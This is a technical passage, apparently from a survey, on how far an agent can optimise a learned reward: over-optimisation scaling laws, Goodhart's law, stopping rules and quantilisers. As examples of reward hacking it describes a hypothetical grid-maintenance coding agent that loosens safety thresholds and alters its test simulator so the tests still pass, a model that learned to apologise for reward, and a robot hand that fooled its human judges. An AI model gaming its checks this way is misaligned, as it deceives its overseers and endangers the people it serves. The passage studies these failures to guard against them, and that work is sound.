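Armstrong and Mindermann's answer is to give the agent "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must already rely on such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. One such assumption might be that nobody consistently picks the option they like least. With it, the agent could rule out the absurd explanation that the person always chooses the worse option, but the assumption would not help it detect the sixfold bias. Observation cannot confirm the assumption either, so a stopping rule that relies on it is only as sound as the judgement of whoever chose the assumption. People's judgements also differ, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

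Estimating how often the person makes mistakes is more practical, and it helps when the mistakes are random. Suppose an agent starts from even odds, asks the same yes-or-no question three times and hears "yes" each time. If it assumes that 5% of answers are wrong, it will be 99.99% sure of the answer. If 30% are wrong and the errors are independent, it should be only 93% sure. An agent that assumes the wrong error rate would still reach the right answer eventually, as Skalse and Abate's result on β implies, but it may stop asking long before then.

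The same step backfires when the bias is systematic. The person who overweights the first score never gives an inconsistent answer, so the agent would estimate an error rate of zero and become even more confident that w is 0.8. Trinh and colleagues' robot could cope with a minority of poor demonstrations, but here every answer is biased in the same direction.

A designer can also widen the agent's model to include more kinds of bias. When the agent in the example allowed for overweighting, its expected loss rose from 0 to 1, which was more accurate, but it could not then choose between A and C. To choose, it would need evidence that the bias does not distort, such as how the person feels after living with A for a month. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that the wider model need only be roughly right, provided that it includes the correct type of bias, which somebody still has to think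 of. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier study that tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour on similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

The last repair is to check whether any of the agent's hypotheses explains the person's answers well. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, w would have to be both above 0.5 and below 0.4, so either the person made a mistake or the formula is wrong. When such contradictions are too common to be due to chance, the agent should distrust its model and ask for help, even if its expected loss is low. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) cites work by Bobu and colleagues on measuring this kind of misfit in robots that learn from demonstrations and physical corrections.

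A check like this would not catch the sixfold bias, because w = 0.8 fits every answer perfectly. Testing the agent's predictions on held-back answers, as Zilberstein and colleagues did in the heart transplant survey, does not help if the same bias affects those answers. The check is also weakest when the agent's hypotheses about rewards are most flexible. Skalse and Abate note that if a person takes every action at least occasionally, some reward function makes their behaviour fit the Boltzmann formula exactly. An agent that considers all possible reward functions can therefore never find that the formula fails to fit. Restricting the reward function, for example to a weighted sum of two scores, makes the check possible because it rules out some patterns of answers.

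Comparing different kinds of evidence is a stronger test. If the person's answers point to a w of 0.8 but their satisfaction with past choices points to 0.4, at least one of the agent's assumptions must be wrong. The comparison does not show which one, and it won't reveal an error if both sources share the same bias. Skalse and Abate recommend combining sources and examining learned reward functions carefully before relying on them. They also suggest optimisation methods that allow for errors in the learned reward, so that an undetected error does less damage.

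## How hard a learned objective can be optimised

The damage from an undetected error depends on what the agent can do. How much the agent needs to know also depends on what it can do, even when its model of the person is right.

### A new option can reopen the questions

Suppose the agent with options A, B and C has heard that the person prefers A to B. It knows that w is between 0.5 and 1, and it has stopped asking because its expected loss is only 0.1. It then searches harder and finds a fourth option, D, with a first score of 30 and a second score of −40. D's utility is

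30w − 40(1 − w) = 70w − 40

On average D is worth 12.5 and A is worth 7.5, so an agent that maximises expected utility switches to D, as does one that minimises its maximum regret. But D is the best option only when w is above two thirds, and it is worth −5 if w is 0.5. Although the posterior hasn't changed, the agent is less ready to act by every measure of regret.

| Measure | Without D (agent takes A) | With D (agent takes D) |
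|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Expected loss | 0.1 | 1.77 |
| 95% quantile of regret | 0.75 | 9.25 |
| Minimax regret | 1 | 11 |

The agent should therefore start asking again. It could ask whether the person prefers D to A, which is true if w is above two thirds. If the answer is yes, D is certain to be the best option, and if it is no, the agent does best to take C. The answer is worth 1.72, more than the agent gained from its first question. Before the agent found D, learning whether w was above two thirds would have been worth only about 0.06.

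In their work on heart transplants, Zilberstein and colleagues point out that a regret bound for one set of feasible options does not generally transfer to another, which is why their survey aimed for accurate weights instead. If the learned and true weights both have length 1 and differ by at most ε, the learned utility of an outcome of length 1 is off by at most ε, and the possible error grows in proportion to the outcome's length. A's scores have a length of 10 and D's have a length of 50, so the largest possible error is five times as large for D as for A. A stronger search tends to find options with extreme scores, which magnify small errors in the weights.

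It magnifies large errors too. When the agent was certain that w was 0.8 and the person's true w was 0.4, choosing A left the person 2 worse off. With D available, the agent chooses D and expects a utility of 16, but the person gets −12, which is 18 worse than B or C. The agent still calculates an expected loss of zero, so in this case finding D does not prompt it to ask anything.

### Goodhart's law and the optimiser's curse

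Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with exams. Students who know more usually get higher marks, but under enough pressure some will raise their marks by cheating, without learning more.

Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on keeping outages low and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. A less competent agent would have had trouble getting any change to the code accepted.

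The mildest form of the problem is that optimisation selects for errors in the proxy as well as for true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a proxy that equals the true reward plus an independent random error. If both have normal distributions and the error averages zero, then

expected true reward = m + (proxy score − m) × V / (V + N)

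Here m is the average true reward, V is the variance of the true reward and N is the variance of the error. When V and N are equal, half of the amount by which a score exceeds the average is, on average, error.

Suppose m is 0 and both variances are 1. If an agent takes the highest-scoring of 100 options, its proxy score will average about 3.5 and its true reward about 1.8. With 10,000 options, the averages are about 5.4 and 2.7. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate is likely to be worse than estimated, and more so the more options there are.

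More search still helped in this example, raising the true reward from 1.8 to 2.7. Under these assumptions, the true reward always rises with the proxy score. An agent that knows V and N can also use the formula to correct its estimates. Averaging over a correct posterior has the same effect, so the 12.5 for option D was uncertain but not inflated.

A fall in the true reward must have another cause. Gao and colleagues think the main one is that optimisation reaches options unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were better throughout the data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and the optimised system will then write answers longer than anyone wants. The link between length and quality may also have been indirect, perhaps because well-informed writers had more to say. Padding would then add length but no information. Finally, a capable system may interfere with the proxy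 itself, as the grid agent did with its simulator. Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak for this and warned that their measurements might not hold for stronger ones.

### Low error and high regret

Developers usually test a reward model by how well it predicts held-out comparisons. This measures its average error over the responses in the data, but regret depends on its error on the particular response that optimisation selects.

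Suppose a language model gives a certain harmful response once in a million times. A reward model scores every other response correctly, between 0 and 1, but gives the harmful one a score of 10 when its true value is −10. Its mean squared error over the language model's responses is 0.0004, which looks almost perfect. Yet a system that maximises the score will give the harmful response every time. Testing more of the language model's responses is unlikely to reveal the problem, because a developer would have to check nearly 700,000 of them to have an even chance of seeing the harmful one.

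Fluri and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low error on the training data does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. A similar gap appears in practice. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a comparison between reward models that reason in writing before scoring and ones that give only a score. Those that reasoned did consistently better on validation tests, but their lead shrank and often reversed when researchers used the two kinds to train language models.

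Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation error were equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they had learned from. But those models all had the same design and source of data. Validation error may therefore help developers choose between similar reward models, but it does not limit the regret from optimising any of them.

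### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers had often seen reward models fail under heavy optimisation, but measuring the effect carefully would have taken a very large number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the true reward, used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels.

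They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. For both methods, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the responses had moved from those of the starting model. This is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become, averaged over the optimised system's responses. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

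In both cases the true reward first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward followed

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α reflects how quickly the true reward rises at first and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

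Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised harder. More data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results substantially, but going over the same ones four times made no difference.

When Gao and colleagues used a language model five times as large, the true reward peaked at nearly the same divergence from the original model, and the gap between proxy and true reward barely changed. This is evidence against the idea that stronger systems exploit a proxy faster. However, they compared only two sizes, and neither model could do much more than write a response.

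The same rise and fall appears in newer methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. It found that the formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

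A system can exploit even a trivial flaw in a reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model kept apologising, which earned inflated rewards, until the training run collapsed.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues have since derived one, which limits how much true reward any system can gain:

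gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the cap on the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula combines two limits. First, a system that stays within K of its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), even if it knows the true reward perfectly. Second, the system has learned nothing about responses that were never in a comparison, so even with no cap on K, it can do no better than pick the best relevant response among those compared. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt.

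Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with ln(pM). With a smaller K, the developers waste some of what they have learned, and with a larger one, they risk over-optimising. Making more optimisation safe takes a lot of data, since raising K by 1 requires 2.7 times as many comparisons. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only 37%.

To test the formula, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of true reward, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached. With the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M fitted almost as well (99.0%), but √(ln M) fitted significantly better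 with the larger proxies. The pattern also held when about a third of the labels were wrong.

These results support the formula for the peak's height, but they give less information about where the peak is, which a developer needs to know when setting K. The researchers found each peak by checking the true reward, which developers who rely on human judgements cannot easily do. A developer would not know p either. The formula therefore shows how K should change as data accumulates, but not what its initial value should be. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with real human preferences for future work.

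### What happens at the limit

Marklund and colleagues ask what happens when there is no cap and the agent is capable enough to find the true maximum of its proxy. They call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, t. The threshold lies somewhere between the performance of an untrained agent, like the robot that falls over, and that of a highly capable agent with an arbitrary objective. They prove that, to stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

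(1/a) × D(t, b)

bits of information about the designer's preferences. Here b is slightly above the average performance under an arbitrary objective. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses, one with probability t of heads and the other with probability b. The remaining number, a, is the best chance that a capable agent would have of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might find itself in.

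If t is 0.5 and b is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. Since a choice between two options provides at most one bit, this would take at least 4 million comparisons. The number is so large because the designer has to identify a very long list of safe outcomes, since any one of them will probably turn out to be impossible.

The theorem assumes that an agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. But in the example with A, B, C and D, the single number w determines the value of every option, including those the agent has not found yet. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, and argue that such grouping would not help much because similar outcomes are usually possible or impossible together. In their model, though, the values of different groups are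 still unrelated. Like the result on monotone preferences, the theorem shows how much an agent would have to learn if human preferences had very little structure, but not how much structure they have.

A second theorem is more encouraging. The agent now maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the untrained policies)

so λ sets the optimisation pressure. Under a mild condition, Marklund and colleagues prove that for any limit on the number of bits, however low, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ do better than the untrained policies. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". A proxy that would lead to catastrophe under full optimisation can therefore still be useful under moderate optimisation. The proof shows that a suitable λ exists but gives no way to find it.

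### Stopping before the true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues offer a way to find a safe stopping point if someone can bound how wrong the proxy is. They first measured how often optimising a proxy further starts to lower the true reward. They generated grids, cliff-edge paths, branching trees and random environments, each with a true reward function and a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts. For each proxy, they increased the optimisation pressure step by step, from random behaviour to the best policy according to the proxy. In 19.3% of 30,400 runs, the true reward rose and then fell. The falls tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward function, and when the agent gave more weight to later rewards.

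Their explanation is geometric. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's expected reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function has a direction in which reward rises fastest. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they point in the same direction within this shape, so the angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how wrong the proxy is.

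A two-dimensional example shows how the true reward can fall while the proxy rises. In a room, the proxy increases fastest to the north and the true reward increases fastest to the north-west, 45° away. A person starts in the middle and walks north. Each metre adds 1 to the proxy and 0.71 to the true reward. The person then reaches a wall that runs 60° east of north. The fastest way to keep increasing the proxy is to follow the wall in that direction, where each metre adds only 0.5 to the proxy. This direction is 105° away from north-west, so each metre also subtracts 0.26 from the true reward.

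Karwowski and colleagues prove that along the steepest path, the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases. Each time the path hits a new boundary, it turns further from the proxy's direction, making the true reward more likely to fall.

This leads to their stopping rule. Suppose the true direction is known to be within θ of the proxy's, and the next step is at an angle φ to the proxy's. In the worst case, the true direction lies on the opposite side and the step is φ + θ away from it. The true reward can fall only if this total is more than 90°, which happens exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ. The optimiser should therefore stop as soon as

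(increase in proxy reward) / (change in policy) < sin θ × (magnitude of the proxy reward)

In the room, the proxy's magnitude is 1, so the person stops when the gain per metre falls below sin θ. Walking along the wall gains 0.5 per metre. If θ is 45°, sin θ is 0.71, so the person stops at the wall. If θ is 20°, sin θ is 0.34, so the person can safely continue along it. The true direction is then at most 80° from the direction of travel, so each metre adds at least 0.17 to the true reward.

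If the proxy's gain per unit of distance keeps falling, as it does on the steepest path, the rule picks the point on the path that guarantees the most true reward across all the reward functions within θ of the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues also show how to find the policy with the highest guaranteed reward without being confined to one path. The agent maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty for the part of its behaviour at right angles to the proxy's direction, and the penalty increases with tan θ.

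When the researchers repeated their experiments with the stopping rule, the true reward never fell. But stopping early also gave up a lot of reward, with average losses ranging from about 10% in the random environments to 44% on the cliff-edge paths. The losses varied widely. In the random environments, the median loss was only about 0.1%, and in some runs the rule increased the final reward.

The losses come from planning for the worst case. If the true direction in the room had been north-east instead of north-west, each metre along the wall would have added 0.97 to the true reward, and the person would have missed that gain by stopping. The rule therefore suits tasks where a fall in true reward would be much worse than a missed gain. The losses were smaller when θ was small.

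The stopping rule depends on the value used for θ, the angle between the two reward functions. If that value is too large, the optimiser stops too soon but the guarantee holds, whereas a value that is too small may lead to a result as bad as with no rule at all. The researchers could calculate θ in their experiments because they had created both reward functions. Elsewhere, they suggest estimating it from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expert judgements of the true reward.

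Preference elicitation can also provide an estimate of θ. The heart transplant survey was designed to learn each person's weights to within 0.05, or an angle of 2.9°. With that θ, an optimiser could continue until the proxy's gain per unit of distance had fallen to 5% of its maximum. But this estimate leaves out misspecification. For the person who overweights the first score, the learned weights are 42° from the true ones, while the agent would estimate that θ is close to zero.

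An optimiser can also use the rule to decide when to ask for more information. With a θ of 45°, the person in the room could ask questions at the wall instead of stopping there. Once the answers had reduced θ to 30°, whose sine is 0.5, it would be safe to go on. Karwowski and colleagues describe an algorithm that optimises until the next step might reduce the true reward, obtains a more accurate reward function with a smaller θ, and continues. They prove that if further requests can make θ as small as necessary, the algorithm reaches the truly optimal policy after a finite number of requests.

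They did not test this algorithm, and it would be hard to apply to a large system, where even estimating how often a policy takes each action takes a lot of computation and is imprecise. It does avoid a problem with deciding in advance that the agent knows enough. The agent asks only when its next step depends on something it does not know, just as finding option D made it worth asking about w again.

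### Limits in language-model training

Developers of language models use simpler limits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which training adjusts the language model to increase the reward model's score minus a penalty. The penalty grows as the language model's responses diverge from those of a copy of the starting model.

Gao and colleagues found that this penalty only stopped the optimisation sooner. At any divergence, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty, but the proxy score was higher with it. A developer watching only the proxy score would therefore have thought the penalty was helping. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

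They also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while a very small, well-placed change can alter its behaviour substantially. A cap on divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be too loose for another.

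Other limits target errors in the reward model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends estimating the reward model's uncertainty, often by training several reward models and seeing where they disagree. Disagreement can reveal errors that differ between models, but it will miss an error that they all learned from the same data. A preference for long answers may be one such error, because users themselves tend to prefer them. In the 2024 study of direct training methods, correcting for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Marklund and colleagues explain that such repairs fall short because a designer can rule out any particular failure after discovering it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

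Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and update the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a fixed amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd ln k to the true reward. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but going from ten to eleven adds less than 0.1βd. The estimate assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first. Updating does not reduce the optimiser's curse, which affects α rather than β. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model continually, using the language model's internal activity, so that a flaw such as overrating apologies does not last long enough for the language model to exploit it.

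The proxy score may keep rising after the true reward has started to fall, so developers need another way to detect the fall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the finished system with new human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. Human judges can also be fooled, and Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball.

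A cap on KL divergence also limits only an average, so it can still let a rare response become much more likely. In the earlier example, the starting model gave a harmful response once in a million times. Best-of-n sampling can make any response at most n times likelier, so taking the best of 60,000 samples, at a divergence of 10, gives the harmful response only about 6% of the time. A method free to concentrate on that one response could produce it 9.5% of the time at a divergence of just 1. To protect against rare disasters, a designer can instead cap how much likelier any single action may become, as a quantiliser does.

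## Quantilisers: limiting optimisation instead of finishing learning

A quantiliser chooses at random from the best few of the actions that a trusted source, such as a careful person, might have taken. It ranks those actions by what it has learned about people's preferences, so it can do better than its source, but it is unlikely to do anything that the source would almost never do. Jessica Taylor proposed the design, and *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises the results. In one example, an AI system told to cure cancer finds that it could lower cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. A maximiser would do this if its proxy scored the plan highest, but a quantiliser probably would not, because people hardly ever try such a thing.

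The agent needs a trusted distribution T, which gives each action a probability, a proxy that scores the actions, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the algorithm formally. In outline, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It ranks the actions by proxy score, with the best first.
2. It goes down the ranking and adds up the actions' probabilities under T until the total reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, it counts only the part that fits.
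3. It picks one of these actions at random, with each action's chance equal to the probability it counted divided by q.

When q is 1, the agent imitates its source. As q approaches 0, it comes to choose the highest-scoring action the source would ever take.

Suppose the agent with options A, B, C and D is certain that w is 0.8. It scores D at 16, A at 8, C at 6 and B at 2. A trusted adviser would choose C 49% of the time, A 30%, B 20% and D 1%. With a q of 0.1, the agent draws from the highest-scoring 10% of the adviser's choices, which consists of D's 1% and 9 of A's 30 percentage points. It therefore chooses D with probability 0.1 and A with probability 0.9. The table shows how the person fares on average if the agent is right, and if w is really 0.4.

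| Agent | Chance of D | Utility if w is 0.8 | Utility if w is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 1% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.5 | 2% | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 10% | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 16 | −12 |

The quantilisers gain less than the maximiser when the agent is right but lose far less when it is wrong, and using them does not require knowing which is the case.

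### Why hidden costs stay bounded

A quantiliser never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. If P(a) is the quantiliser's probability of choosing action a, then

P(a) ≤ T(a) / q

Let c(a) be the action's hidden cost, meaning any harm that the proxy leaves out. It may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

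expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × (expected cost under the trusted distribution)

Suppose an action does one million units of hidden harm and the trusted source takes it once in a million times. Its expected harm under the trusted distribution is 1 unit. A quantiliser with a q of 0.01 takes the action at most once in 10,000 times, so the expected harm is at most 100 units. If a maximiser selects the action, the harm is one million units. The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 100 times the trusted source's for every possible hidden harm, so nobody has to work out in advance which actions are harmful or why.

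No other agent with this guarantee has a higher expected proxy score. If an agent made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted source does, it would break the bound if all the hidden cost lay in that action. To respect the bound whatever the hidden cost, an agent must therefore give each action a probability of at most T(a)/q. It scores highest by giving the best actions that much probability and the rest none, which is what a quantiliser does.

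The same argument explains why the agent chooses at random. If an agent always took the action at the 95th percentile, all the hidden harm could lie in that one action, even though the choice might look moderate. Carey points out that an agent maximising a weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to human behaviour can have the same problem, because it too may settle on a single action.

Randomising an agent's actions is not enough to protect against a faulty reward signal without a trusted distribution to draw them from. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that can reach two states. The reward signal is accurate in one, where it reads just under 1, and faulty in the other, where it reads 1 when the true reward is 0. Because one action leads to the accurate state and a great many lead to the faulty one, an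 agent that randomises its actions by a standard method will spend nearly all its time in the faulty state.

### Choosing q instead of deciding when to commit

The designer of a quantiliser can adjust by degrees how heavily the agent relies on what it has learned so far, rather than choosing a moment to commit. The designer might start a new system with q close to 1 and lower it as evidence about the proxy accumulates. Halving q makes the agent twice as selective. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) loosely compares a quantiliser with a q of 0.001 to a person whose ability is one in a thousand.

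The evidence that justifies a lower q is evidence about the proxy's average error. Suppose that, over actions drawn from the trusted distribution, the proxy overestimates the true utility by at most k on average. Treating the overestimate as the hidden cost gives

expected true utility ≥ (expected proxy score) − k/q

Lowering q raises both the expected proxy score and the possible loss, k/q. If proxy scores under the trusted distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the top fraction q averages 100 − 50q. The guaranteed true utility, 100 − 50q − k/q, is then highest when q is √(k/50). For a k of 2, the best q is 0.2, which guarantees a true utility of 80. If better evidence reduces k to 0.5, the best q is 0.1 and the guarantee rises to 90. In this example, the average error has to fall by a factor of four to justify halving q.

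To estimate k, developers can draw actions from the trusted distribution and compare the proxy's scores with people's considered judgements of the results. A narrow posterior can't replace this check, because the agent that was wrongly certain about w had one. Even this check can miss rare errors. If developers check 10,000 actions and find no overestimates, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 actions are overrated. If an overestimate could be as large as 20, on a scale where ordinary values lie between 0 and 1, then k could be 0.006. With a q of 0.01, the possible loss would be 0.6, which is most of the ordinary scale. If overestimates can be arbitrarily large, no number of samples can put a limit on k.

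Gillen turns this idea into an explicit rule. The agent has a fixed distribution over utility functions and a generalisation bound, which limits how badly that distribution predicts the true utility of ordinary policies on average. Dividing the bound by q gives a looser limit for a more selective agent. The agent considers every utility function within that limit and chooses the mixture of policies with the best worst case. As the bound tightens, the agent optimises harder. If the bound is on the average distance between proxy and true utility, as in Taylor's earlier proof, the best mixture is always a quantiliser. With Gillen's bound, the agent sometimes also avoids the highest-scoring policies because their estimates are too noisy.

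Gillen tried the rule only on toy examples with an invented bound. Real bounds can be very loose. For example, one theoretical upper bound on the error of a program that recognises handwritten digits is about 16%, while its estimated error is 1.8%. A bound that loose would keep q much higher than the proxy's real accuracy warrants.

*AISC team report* (2023), from a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility function should maximise expected utility. The case for using a quantiliser instead is that nobody can be sure the agent's beliefs are well calibrated. Giving the agent further beliefs about how its beliefs might be wrong doesn't solve this, because those beliefs can be wrong too.

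### When to imitate, quantilise or maximise

Carey divides true performance into the proxy reward and an "implicit reward" that the designer left out. Carey assumes that human demonstrations are adequate, so the implicit reward averages at least −k over them. People may forget to mention a danger, but they rarely run into it themselves. Which agent has the best guarantee then depends on how the proxy can be wrong.

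- If the proxy may overestimate performance but never underestimates it, a quantiliser has the best guarantee.
- If the proxy may underestimate performance without limit but overestimates it by at most c, a maximiser is guaranteed the highest proxy score minus c, and an imitator is guaranteed the average proxy score minus k. One of these two always beats a quantiliser's guarantee.
- If the errors are unlimited in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

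The last case arises when ordinary actions have large hidden benefits as well as large hidden costs. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden value of 1,000 and the other half −1,000. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. If the harmful half has slightly higher proxy scores, a quantiliser with a q of 0.5 always chooses from it. This case may be realistic for an agent with broad powers, since small actions can have enormous consequences much later. A narrow task is more likely to fit the first case, if the designer has put everything important into either the proxy or the demonstrations.

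Even in the first case, a quantiliser is worth using only if some fairly common actions score much better than average. Suppose 89% of what people do is ordinary work, worth 20. Another 10% is skilled work, worth 80. The last 1% exploits a flaw in the proxy, which scores it at 90 when its true value is −100. Imitating people is then worth 24.8 on average. Lowering q to 0.11 removes the ordinary work and raises the average to 63.6. At 0.05 the average falls to 44, and at 0.01 the agent only exploits the flaw. So q must be low enough to exclude most of the mediocre work, but not so low that only the actions the proxy overrates remain.

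If no safe action scored well, no value of q would help, and the designer would need a better proxy. The designer could avoid this by setting a goal that the agent can certainly achieve safely. For example, the designer might ask for a single paperclip, give no credit for more, and leave wire and simple tools within reach. Many safe plans should then score close to the maximum. This relies on people correctly predicting that a safe plan exists, which is easier for paperclips than for research.

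Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated environments where maximising the proxy led to bad behaviour. In a pinball game, for instance, the program could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. The quantilisers, which learned by imitating the best-scoring human games, outperformed the maximisers in all three environments. Compared with plain imitation, a quantiliser with a q of 0.01 did substantially better at controlling a hopping robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse in pinball and in a task where a car has to climb a hill. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, so it did not predict where the method would work best. The guarantee also does not account for the programs having to learn the human distribution from a limited number of games (only 380 for pinball).

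### Finding a distribution to trust

A quantiliser's guarantee depends on the distribution it samples from. If actions drawn from that distribution cause a disaster one time in a hundred, a quantiliser with a q of 0.01 may cause one every time. Human behaviour is the obvious choice of distribution, but in practice developers would have to use a model trained to imitate it. The quantiliser can then multiply the model's errors as well as people's. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* notes that language models are trained on a great deal of fiction, which may distort their predictions of what people would do.

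Other commenters there think developers could build a quantiliser today by sampling many responses from a language model they trust, using a reward model to estimate the score that marks the top fraction, and rejecting everything below it. One of these commenters expects the result to perform too poorly to be useful. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantiliser more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a comment on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought calls training one an open problem. Rejecting samples works only while the agent can draw enough of them.

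This becomes a serious limit when good actions are rare. Finding an action in the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples on average, so if people would hit on a brilliant plan once in a billion attempts, the agent needs about a billion samples. A more efficient search could reduce the computation but not the risk, because the agent needs a q of about one in a billion to choose the plan reliably, and the bound then allows it to make a disaster up to about a billion times more likely too. The design therefore suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough. MIRI mentions a variant called "targeted-impact" quantilisation, which requires low impact only within a specified domain so that the agent can have a larger effect elsewhere.

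A quantiliser might also hand its work over to a maximiser, since building one may be an effective way to get a result that only needs to be good enough. MIRI replies that a quantiliser will probably avoid this if people would rarely do it, because the bound applies to building a maximiser as it does to any other action. But if building more capable software is a normal part of the job, the trusted distribution offers little protection. Gillen accepts that a quantiliser may create a maximiser and suggests a separate penalty for plans that give it much more power than expected.

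### Risk that multiplies over many steps

The bound applies to a single choice. If an agent quantilises each step separately, it can make each step up to 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so a sequence of t steps can become up to (1/q)^t times as likely. With a q of 0.1, that is a factor of ten billion after ten steps.

For example, suppose an agent twice names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount each time. The trusted distribution is uniform and q is 0.125. If the agent quantilises each choice separately, it always names two numbers above 0.875. Under the trusted distribution this happens in one game in 64, so if all the hidden cost lies in those games, the agent multiplies the expected hidden cost by 64. If the agent instead quantilises the pair as a whole, it picks from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Both numbers are then above 0.875 only one time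 in eight, so the expected hidden cost grows by a factor of 8, which is 1/q.

Choosing a whole plan at once preserves the guarantee, but an agent usually has to react to events as they happen. Gillen suggests choosing one action at a time, with probabilities that depend on the earlier actions, so that complete plans still occur with the right frequencies. To do this exactly, the agent must know how each action changes its chance of ending up with one of the top plans, which is hard to calculate for realistic tasks.

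The problem also disappears if hidden costs add up from step to step. The expected cost of each step is then at most 1/q times what it would be if the trusted source were acting, and so is the total. This assumption is often plausible, but not always. For example, suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the trusted source would do either with equal probability. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The right sequence of trades could then launch dangerous software, even though no single trade is unusual.

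Vanessa Kosoy adapted quantilisers to tasks in which actions move an agent between a finite number of states. Each state may carry an unknown penalty, and the penalties add up over time, with later ones counting for less. A reference policy takes the place of the trusted distribution. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

(average proxy reward) − η × R

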